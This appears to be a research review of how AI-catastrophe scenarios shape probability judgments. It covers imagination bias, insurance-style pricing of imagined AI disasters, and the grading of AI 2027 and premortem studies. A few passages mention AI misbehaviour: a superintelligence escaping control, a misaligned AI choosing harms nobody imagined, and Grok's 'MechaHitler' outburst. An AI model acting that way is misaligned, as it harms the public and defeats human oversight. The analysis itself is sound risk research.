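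In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference. Carroll suggested that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

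*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, found that people who explain or imagine a possibility generally become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume it is true in order to do the task. They then see the problem in light of that assumption, judge evidence by how well it fits, and look for more evidence that fits, so they give less weight to the alternatives. If he is right, any task that requires people to treat something as true will have this effect, including answering the prompt "It is 2035 and AI has gone badly. What happened?"

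Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, list several studies in which imagining an event made it seem likelier, then ask what happens when people struggle to picture it. The effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. This may matter for the choice of ending. A gradual loss of human influence over thirty years is much harder to picture than a takeover by a single AI, so a reader who tries and fails may come away thinking it less likely than before, however good the argument for it is.

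#### Tests closer to AI scenarios

The evidence on AI itself is thin. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. One came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field picked as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. Another was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction or AGI. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

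Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough for Field to rule out chance. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, roughly 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. It does suggest that reading a dramatic story for five minutes won't greatly change the views of people who already work on AI.

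*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that newcomers to the subject changed their estimates more often than experts did. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They then heard Soares present the case from his book, followed by a moderated conversation that included counterarguments. When they answered again afterwards, the average had risen from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

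The study tested a talk rather than a scenario, and it had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The speaker was also one of the researchers. Newcomers had more to learn, so the shift in their views may have been reasonable. But their confidence also rose the most, and listening to one side's best advocate for an hour doesn't obviously justify being much more confident.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested vividness directly in a much larger experiment. American parents read about two climates in 2050, one after strong action and one after little, in either a dry report or AI-written letters. The letters were in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of the parent's own grown-up child. They lowered the perceived likelihood of the good future, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for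 the child's, but did not significantly raise the perceived likelihood of the bad one.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because parents who read the dry report had to think about both futures too. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 of 2,422 people who had read both descriptions. The groups that received letters ended up considerably smaller than the group that received the report, which may mean that the people who stayed were different. Still, the result is a useful warning that a frightening story may make success seem harder to reach instead of making disaster seem more likely.

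#### Does the opposite story cure it?

Imagining a different outcome may only partly correct for the pull of a convincing story. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an experiment by the psychologist Craig Anderson, who showed people invented data on whether risk-taking makes for better firefighters. Some explained why it would, and others explained why it wouldn't. They came to believe in the relationship they had explained, even after Anderson told them he had made up the data. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, weakened the belief without removing it.

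The remedy can also backfire. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of research on prediction, reports that people who had used one scenario to forecast demand for mobile phones became *more* confident in that forecast after seeing an opposing scenario. Perhaps they felt they had considered everything. Litchfield and Fan similarly worry that people with several good explanations may feel they don't need more data. A second ending is still worth writing, but its author shouldn't assume that it will offset the persuasive effect of the first.

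### Experts on Canada and Japan

Consultants had been selling scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested the exercises on those experts. He reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises the experiment on Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked the experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or hold together, and many futures for the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after the exercise.

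Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to roughly 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each future had become more believable as the expert filled in details, such as Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta moving towards the United States. Tetlock writes that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Scaling a 158% total back to 100% would reduce a 30% estimate for one kind of break-up to about 19%.

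The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for things that then didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, because it depends on how history turned out in two countries, while a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens. Canada stayed together, but Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for independence in 1995.

The people most affected were specialists on the country in question who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odd possibilities. An open-minded specialist can probably invent a believable path to almost any outcome and then come to believe it.

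This seems to conflict with Field's survey, in which experts barely changed their views, possibly because Tetlock's experts had to work through the scenarios themselves, while Field's spent a few minutes reading somebody else's. If so, a backward scenario is more likely to mislead its author and the participants in a long workshop than readers who skim it. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI scenarios.

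### What a story can establish

Defenders of scenarios can reply that they meant only to show that a disaster is possible, not to estimate its probability, and that a single story is enough for that. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible.

A convincing story is a good answer to a claim that something can't happen. Suppose an official says that a ban on new AI models could never make war more likely, because fewer people would have dangerous AI. Barak's outline answers this well because it describes how secrecy could frighten a rival. The official then has to find a step in the outline that fails or give up the claim.

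A story shows that an outcome is possible only if every step is possible, and a gap can be hard to see, as with the missing verification technology in *AI 2040*. Possible events also vary widely in probability. One might have a one-in-three chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, and a government with a limited budget needs to know which it is dealing with.

### Adding up the routes

A better reply is that the conjunction rule applies to each route separately, and a disaster may have many routes. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe, even though each story alone would seem far-fetched to a sensible person.

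Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probabilities using scenarios favours outcomes that come from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. Someone who has read one detailed story of AI going well and one of AI going badly may therefore underrate the chance of it going badly, because that story leaves out most of the ways it could happen.

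The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the ten routes are independent. If they all need the same event to happen first, the total chance can be much lower, even though each route still has a 2% chance.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 18% |
| All need one shared event that has a 20% chance | 13% |
| All need one shared event that has a 5% chance | 5% |

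Yudkowsky and Soares would add ten or a hundred stories to Sable's, but in all of them somebody must first build a superintelligence whose aims nobody controls. If that is unlikely, a hundred variations on what the AI does next add little. If it is likely, as they believe, their case rests mostly on the argument for that first step, and the stories mainly show that stopping the AI later would be hard.

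Barak's families have less in common, since a biological attack can happen without a misaligned AI and a coup without a terrorist. The argument from many routes is therefore stronger for a list like his, but the families still share some causes, such as rapid AI progress and governments that are slow to respond.

The 2% figures may also be too high if each came from imagining the route in detail. Ten independent routes at 0.5% each give a combined probability of about 5%, not 18%. Tetlock's experts ran into this problem when they added up the ways Canada could break up. A long list may contain many distinct routes, or one route described in ten ways. There may also be ten routes to safety, and they should be assessed in the same way.

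### Futures nobody has pictured

The remaining reply is that people's initial estimates are too low. A reader's estimate may be close to zero simply because they have never thought about how AI could lead to a war, and a story that raises it would be correcting an error. The garage mechanics who gave too little weight to the causes missing from their chart made this kind of error, and the forecasters in Istanbul who saw only the suspension of relations may have made it too. People have underrated AI before. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

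However, LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, notes that the hedgehogs among Tetlock's experts predicted too *much* change. Experts who make a living by explaining how the world is about to be transformed may not need help imagining it.

The bigger difficulty is that imagining an event raises people's estimates of its probability whether those estimates started too low or too high. Students in Carroll's study became more confident that whichever candidate they had imagined winning, Carter or Ford, would win, and at most one of those shifts was towards the truth. A story may correct an estimate that was too low, but it would have raised an accurate estimate too.

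Readers can separate the useful part of a story's effect from the rest by asking what they learned from it. They might learn, for example, that governments have no reliable way to check whether a rival is secretly training a new model. They could have learned this fact from a dull report, and it is a good reason to reconsider the chance of war. If they can't name any such fact and only find the war easier to picture, they should return to the estimate they had before reading.

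## Attaching probabilities and checking them against events

A reader's estimate before opening a scenario may have been only a hunch. Governments need something better to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that has never happened. Insurers have some practice estimating such risks, because they cover terrorist attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

### Pricing an imaginary bomb

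For most of 2002, after the September 11 attacks, American businesses could hardly buy terrorism insurance, which some property deals require. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* describes how Congress responded with a law that makes insurers offer this cover and commits the government to sharing the losses. To monitor the programme, the US Treasury sends insurers a questionnaire known as a data call. Some questions concern real losses. The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), for example, requires insurers to report what they paid out for cyber extortion in 2025.

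The 2024 data call also included an attack that the Treasury had made up. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. It releases 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and medical treatment for workers in the area.

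The Treasury didn't ask how likely the attack was, and for some purposes it doesn't need to know. The losses alone are enough to work out who would pay what. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, used earlier Treasury scenarios to estimate how much the programme and policyholders would each pay. But an official deciding whether to spend more on guarding radioactive material also needs to know how likely an attack is.

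*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same kind of exercise for AI and adding the missing probability estimate. One team, which could belong to a government, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost. The first team combines these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts another. Decision-makers receive a summary of the total risk.

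In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads traces of it in twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities close the system. This is detailed enough for underwriters to estimate how many people would need treatment and what closing the subway would cost, which they could hardly do from a description like "AI helps a terrorist".

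The story should also contain a decision that could have gone differently. If the AI company had monitored its model and reported the terrorist's questions, security agencies could have checked laboratories before the attack. Underwriters can price the version with monitoring too, and the difference between the two expected losses is a rough estimate of the monitoring's value.

### Adding up the losses

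Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. The aim is to imagine it before it happens, and to counter the common assumption that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

They then treat the total loss over a period as a random number of catastrophes, each with a random cost:

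total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one of them. In the simplest version, a compound Poisson process, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and one catastrophe doesn't make the next more or less likely. The expected loss per year is then

λ × ξ

where λ is the average number of catastrophes a year and ξ is their average cost. The estimate that Carpenter and colleagues recommend adds the imagined catastrophes to the observed ones:

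estimate = (λ × ξ for observed catastrophes) + (λ × ξ for imagined catastrophes)

When several stories describe the same type of catastrophe, they average the figures, and then they add up the types.

An analyst who relies on history will miss most of the second term. Carpenter and colleagues allow that this person may casually notice some fraction of the imagined risk, which they call π. Compared with their own estimate, the analyst's error is

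(π − 1) × λ × ξ

which is negative whenever π is less than 1.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Catastrophe | Average number a year | Average cost | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-enabled cyberattack (observed) | 0.5 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Nerve-agent attack planned with AI (imagined) | 0.02 | $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Power grid failure caused by AI (imagined) | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |

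The full estimate is $2.6 billion a year. An analyst who counts the observed attacks and only a quarter of the imagined risk gets $1.4 billion, which is $1.2 billion less. The formula gives the same difference, since (0.25 − 1) × $1.6 billion = −$1.2 billion.

If these rates are right, there is a 74% chance that a ten-year record would contain neither imagined catastrophe. Counting past events gives the right rate on average, because overestimates from unlucky decades offset the zeros from quiet ones. One grid failure in ten years, for example, would suggest a rate of 0.1 a year, ten times the true one. But the analyst is looking only at catastrophes that haven't happened yet, for which the count is always zero, so counting underestimates their rates. Even a long record without a catastrophe wouldn't be very reassuring for AI, because the systems keep changing.

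The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. In about 97 years out of 100, neither imagined catastrophe happens, yet together they account for more than 60% of the expected cost. A government that set aside $2.6 billion every year would seem overcautious nearly all the time, but would fall far short when a catastrophe happened. Carpenter and colleagues therefore estimate the spread of possible losses as well as the average.

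### Why the underwriters shouldn't write the stories

The comparison favours speculation partly because of how Carpenter and colleagues set it up. They measure the other analyst's error against their own estimate rather than the truth. They also assume that this analyst can't estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters, and that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero.

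Suppose the true rate of the grid failure in the example is 0.001 a year, lower than the underwriters estimated. The true total is then $1.7 billion, so the underwriters' estimate is $0.9 billion too high, while that of the analyst who mostly relied on history is only $0.3 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues accept that speculation can do harm in this way if the writers and the underwriters are both too anxious. They argue that even a biased choice of scenarios is better than none, but that is true only if the underwriters' numbers are roughly right.

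Carpenter and colleagues guard against inflated estimates mainly by keeping the people who write a story separate from the underwriters who rate it. People who have spent months on a story tend to find it more likely, and the underwriters are freer to give it a rate close to zero. To show mathematically that this separation improves the estimate, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters become more accurate as the imagined catastrophe gets bigger. That may be true of absurd stories, but the opposite seems more likely for serious ones, since no insurer has ever paid a claim for the largest catastrophes.

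A vivid story could also affect the underwriters who have to read it. A sensible precaution would be to ask them for the rate of a broad type of event, such as any chemical attack planned with AI, before showing them the story. The broad rate is the one that matters, because the chance of a caesium bomb at that exact corner of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on that Tuesday is almost zero. The story's detail is there to help them estimate the cost.

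Several of the remaining problems are harder to fix. The estimate leaves out catastrophes nobody has imagined, and a team that has put numbers on forty stories may forget about them. Attacks can also come in clusters, such as after hackers discover a new technique, and damage to a power grid spreads to banks and transport. In Barak's hot mess, each setback helps to cause the next, so adding separate estimates for the terrorist attack and the war would miss most of what he is worried about. Carpenter and colleagues believe they could adapt the model to connected risks, but this version treats the risks as independent.

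Another difficulty is that a misaligned AI might learn which harmful acts people have imagined and choose a different one. Terrorism insurers face only part of this problem. Some stories should perhaps stay secret for this reason, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the numbers or add to them.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a method but don't report a trial of it. Even the Treasury's exercise provides little evidence of accuracy, because no such bomb has gone off and nobody knows whether the insurers' estimates were right. The exercise also tests only their ability to estimate costs. Estimating likelihoods, which is the new part, is probably harder.

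### Forecasters at AI Pathways

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had tried something related in 2023, using professional forecasters instead of underwriters. For a two-day workshop called AI Pathways, they prepared four possible worlds set in 2030. The worlds differed in how suddenly very capable AI arrived, how many groups had it, and whether companies and countries cooperated.

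Experts listed developments that could push the world towards each of the four, and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers looked for relevant US government policies and joint actions by leading laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Small teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster then estimated the probabilities.

Participants estimated a 51% chance that more than ten groups would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 if there were controls on AI hardware, and a 68% chance if there were not. A group counted as at the forefront if it had done a training run within a factor of ten of the one that produced "transformative" AI. These estimates are much more useful than saying "hardware controls would help", because they are specific enough to dispute.

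About 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question, so one person changing their mind could move a result noticeably. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The gap of 17 percentage points may not be the effect of the policy. A government that adopts strict hardware controls is probably responding to an alarming event, which might also lead investors to abandon some AI projects. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking about two worlds that are identical until the day the government decides whether to adopt the controls.

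Some of the forecasters also helped write a story for one of the four worlds, an arrangement that Carpenter and colleagues want to avoid. But they could question the AI experts directly, which recent results suggest is useful. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

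This complicates the choice of underwriters. The people with the most distance from AI have been the least accurate about its progress, while company leaders did well but are hardly independent, because they have money at stake. The record on progress doesn't show that superforecasters also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since a disaster depends on much more than the speed of progress. An organiser could collect probabilities from each group separately and publish both sets.

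Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of its effects on society. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two difficult tests of AI ability, one in machine learning research and one in mathematics. But they expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most steps in the hot mess are also effects on society. They depend on how voters, companies and governments react, and there is no clear trend to extrapolate for those reactions.

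### Grading a forward scenario

*AI 2027* is the best test so far of whether a detailed AI scenario can match events. Its authors graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they compared how far AI had advanced with how far they had expected it to. A score of 100% means progress kept to the schedule, and 50% means it went half as fast. The overall score was about 65%, and they judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

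| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by subject gives 58–66%, while treating all 15 separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the less flattering grouped figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is.

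Small choices matter just as much when checking a single prediction. The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the authors predicted 85%, so the August model's 74.5% is only about a fifth of the expected gain. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) notes that another model reached 82% on 29 September, more than three-quarters of the gain and about a month late. It also gives the August model 80% rather than 74.5%, possibly because scores on such tests vary with how many attempts a model gets.

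An error in a graph in the original publication also made the forecast harder to grade. On one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the underlying 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph. An author who hopes to be graded later should keep the calculations as well as the graph.

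The predictions without numbers leave even more room for judgement. The authors admit that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They also predicted no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as the one in 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had only partly prompted this, and the authors left open whether it counts against their prediction.

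#### Other people's grades

About a year after publication, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were just beginning to emerge, and it was too early to test the remaining nine. The first three groups make up 51% of the total. Excluding the nine predictions that could not yet be tested raises that share to 61%, and also excluding the 13 emerging ones raises it to 87%. All three figures are correct, but readers can't interpret any of them without knowing which predictions it counts.

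The person who runs the tracker thinks risks are arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself in spring 2026. The tracker matches the model to a system that appears in the scenario in early 2027, so it arrived about a year early.

*AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a slower timeline to the project, compares the same model's hacking with a passage set in late 2025, which would make the model a few months late. Both comparisons are reasonable, because the scenario contains several AI systems that are good at hacking and there is no definitive way to match a real model to one of them.

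FutureSearch admits that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy, and some of its other parallels are rather loose. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires employees sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch matches this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the decision. Both cases involve treating concern about safety as disloyalty, but the scenario's targets are employees and the real target was a whole company. FutureSearch also noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the story. On balance, the review's author moved the forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

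#### Later in 2026

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

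Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and found that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Their forecasts differed, however. Assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

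Their disagreement shows that a good grade settles little. In February the authors had used the 65% figure to stretch the schedule. The rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, moved to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the schedule assumes that the later part of the story will happen, only more slowly. Someone who expects AI to become excellent at coding and then get stuck on messier work would have predicted much the same for 2025 and 2026. The events graded so far mostly continue existing trends, and the disaster comes after them.

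### Why a backward scenario is harder to score

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so critics could grade it. Barak's outline claims only that if things go badly, they could well go badly by the route it describes, so a peaceful 2035 wouldn't prove it wrong. If a war did break out, historians could compare the war with the outline, but they would have only one case, and by then the comparison would be of limited use.

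Measuring the pace of events doesn't help test a backward scenario either. *AI 2027* based its dates on a view of how fast AI would improve, so a delay counts against that view. In a backward scenario, the dates usually come from the year chosen for the ending, so an event that arrives two years late is little evidence for or against the mechanism.

Readers can still check parts of a story from the AI Pathways workshop against events. The organisers chose an ending in which the world has paused the most advanced AI training by 2030, and one group worked out how that might happen. In the group's story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a similar model to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries, causing resignations, suicides and an assassination. Public outcry leads to a treaty. Export controls have kept China at least five years behind, and it signs in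 exchange for access to computing power.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which is close enough to the story. But Chinese developers passed the level of GPT-4 long ago, whereas in the story they still haven't reached it when the pause begins. The story's reason for China to sign a treaty therefore no longer holds. A treaty may still be possible, but anyone who still finds the ending plausible has to give a different reason for China to sign.

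### Putting dates on the warning signs

Authors can make more of a backward scenario checkable by turning its warning signs into forecasts. Each forecast needs an observable event, a deadline, a probability and somebody to decide whether the event has happened. The AI Pathways organisers handled the vague idea of a "moderate catastrophe" well by defining it as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from a leader or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* similarly describes public forecasting questions tied to the main milestones of two scenarios set in 2035.

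For the hot mess, an author might publish questions like these, with invented probabilities:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, has the US government barred the general release of all new frontier models for at least 90 days? | 15% |
| By the end of 2028, have China's three largest AI developers gone six months without releasing an open model? | 20% |
| If an AI-enabled attack kills at least 50 people in the United States before 2029, does the government impose such a ban within 60 days? | 50% |

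The answers are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. An author who gave the ban 15% would score 0.02 if it didn't happen and 0.72 if it did. An author who knew nothing about the questions could score 0.25 by always answering 50%, so one who regularly scores higher than that is doing worse than someone with no knowledge could.

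The question about the attack is the most valuable of the three because it tests one of the scenario's causal links. It can be scored only if an attack happens, so asking about smaller incidents as well would produce more cases. An author who believes that frightened governments restrict AI should also expect some restriction after a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a day, for example, and can forecast how much.

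These scores would show whether the author understands how governments and companies behave, but not how much a ban raises the chance of war, because checking that would require many bans and at least a few wars. Luck also matters when there are only a few questions. Someone who correctly gives six independent events a 30% chance each will see none of them happen about 12% of the time.

Dates make it harder for an author to maintain a frightening scenario indefinitely. If 2028 ends with no ban and Chinese companies are still releasing open models, the author can give the ending a lower probability, find another route to it, or move the deadlines to 2031. Any of these may be justified, but readers can see which one the author chose and ask why.

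## Whether such exercises improve thinking and decisions

An author can score well on forecasts like these without helping anyone make a decision. People who take part in a backward scenario might find more causes to worry about, become less confident in current policy, or change their priorities, and the new priorities might or might not lead to a better outcome. Readers can easily confuse these four results, for example by treating evidence that teams thought of more reasons for failure as a reason to expect fewer failures.

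### More causes

People often claim that looking back from an imagined future improves foresight by 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Gary Klein cited the experiment in a 2007 article recommending the premortem, writing that people who imagine that a future event has already happened are 30% better able to "correctly identify" the reasons for it.

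*The premortem*, an online chapter that compares Klein's wording with the original experiment, describes a more modest result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons. If one group lists ten ways for AI policy to fail and another lists 13, the extra three could be the most important on the list, or they could all restate a single problem, such as poor coordination.

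The comparison also changes two things at once. Somebody who reads "It is 2035 and the war has happened" learns both that the war is in the past and that it is certain, so the 30% figure alone can't show which of these helps. If certainty accounts for most of the gain, an author could skip the imagined look back and ask why a war is bound to happen.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence, from an experiment described in the same chapter. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, without knowing which technique had produced it. The premortem teams found more risks that scored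 well on both and suggested better changes to the plan.

The plan came from a real case, so the researchers could also check which teams spotted the dangers that people missed at the time. The premortem teams did better on this too, and this result comes much closer to Klein's "correctly identify". But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, which all worked on the same torpedo. They were also engineers considering an engineering problem, and no group of officials knows AI-driven wars as well as engineers know engineering.

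People who use premortems at work report similar benefits. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Staff there thought the technique had greatly improved their ability to identify risks. This is the users' own opinion, so it deserves less weight than the torpedo experiment.

All of this evidence is about lists of reasons. Writing a backward scenario also involves joining the reasons into a chain, which takes far longer, and these studies don't show whether doing so reveals anything that a 45-minute list would miss.

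### Less confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. They reported that imagining the plan had failed, a method called a premortem, reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Measuring confidence before a group discusses remedies will therefore show a larger effect than measuring it at the end.

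Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, repeated the test with 53 students and a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password within five days after a possible security breach. Some students did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, by a margin of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost about as much confidence as those who did it alone.

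Lowering people's confidence improves their judgement only if they were overconfident. Suppose a premortem lowers someone's estimate of a plan's chance of success from 90% to 70%. The new estimate is more accurate if 60% of such plans succeed, but less accurate if 90% do. Both experiments measured how confident students felt, but finding out whether they had been overconfident would require comparing their estimates with how often such plans succeed.

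Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities to futures they had imagined in detail. Students who imagine a plan failing may lose confidence in it for the same reason, whether or not they have found a real weakness. If imagining alone were responsible, students who imagined success should have become more confident than those who did the unrelated task. In Keysor and colleagues' experiment they did not become significantly more confident, which counts slightly against this explanation. But with about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

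Studies of ordinary scenario planning, in which people consider several possible futures, have found different effects on people's confidence in their judgments. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviews two earlier experiments. In a 1993 experiment, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they became less sure. In a 1996 experiment, psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident than a comparison group in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues' own study of working experts found almost no overall change. At an American port, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

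The wording of the question may matter more than the method. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people for high and low values of British house prices a year ahead, with some asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The average gap between high and low was £66,000–85,000 for "probable", £83,000–100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000–213,000 for "surprising". The pattern for Covid deaths was similar but weaker.

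These results suggest that asking people for plausible events does very little to stretch their thinking beyond what is probable. Scenario writers nearly always ask for plausible events, and many of them believe the effect is larger. An author who wants unfamiliar causes could ask each participant for one that would surprise them. This would widen the range of guesses but not necessarily make them more accurate.

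### Different choices

People can identify many reasons a plan might fail and still not change it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. Teams found an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, yet few teams simplified their games, presumably because they liked the levels. A ministry might similarly list many ways its AI strategy could fail and still keep its favourite programme.

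Phadnis and colleagues did find that participants' choices changed. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, which were deciding what to build for the next 30 years. The participants included heads of haulage companies, transport executives and government planners. Beforehand, each participant judged whether the agency should make each investment. In the morning, they worked in groups that each considered one scenario and voted with poker chips on which investments would be useful or wasteful. After lunch, they heard about the other scenarios.

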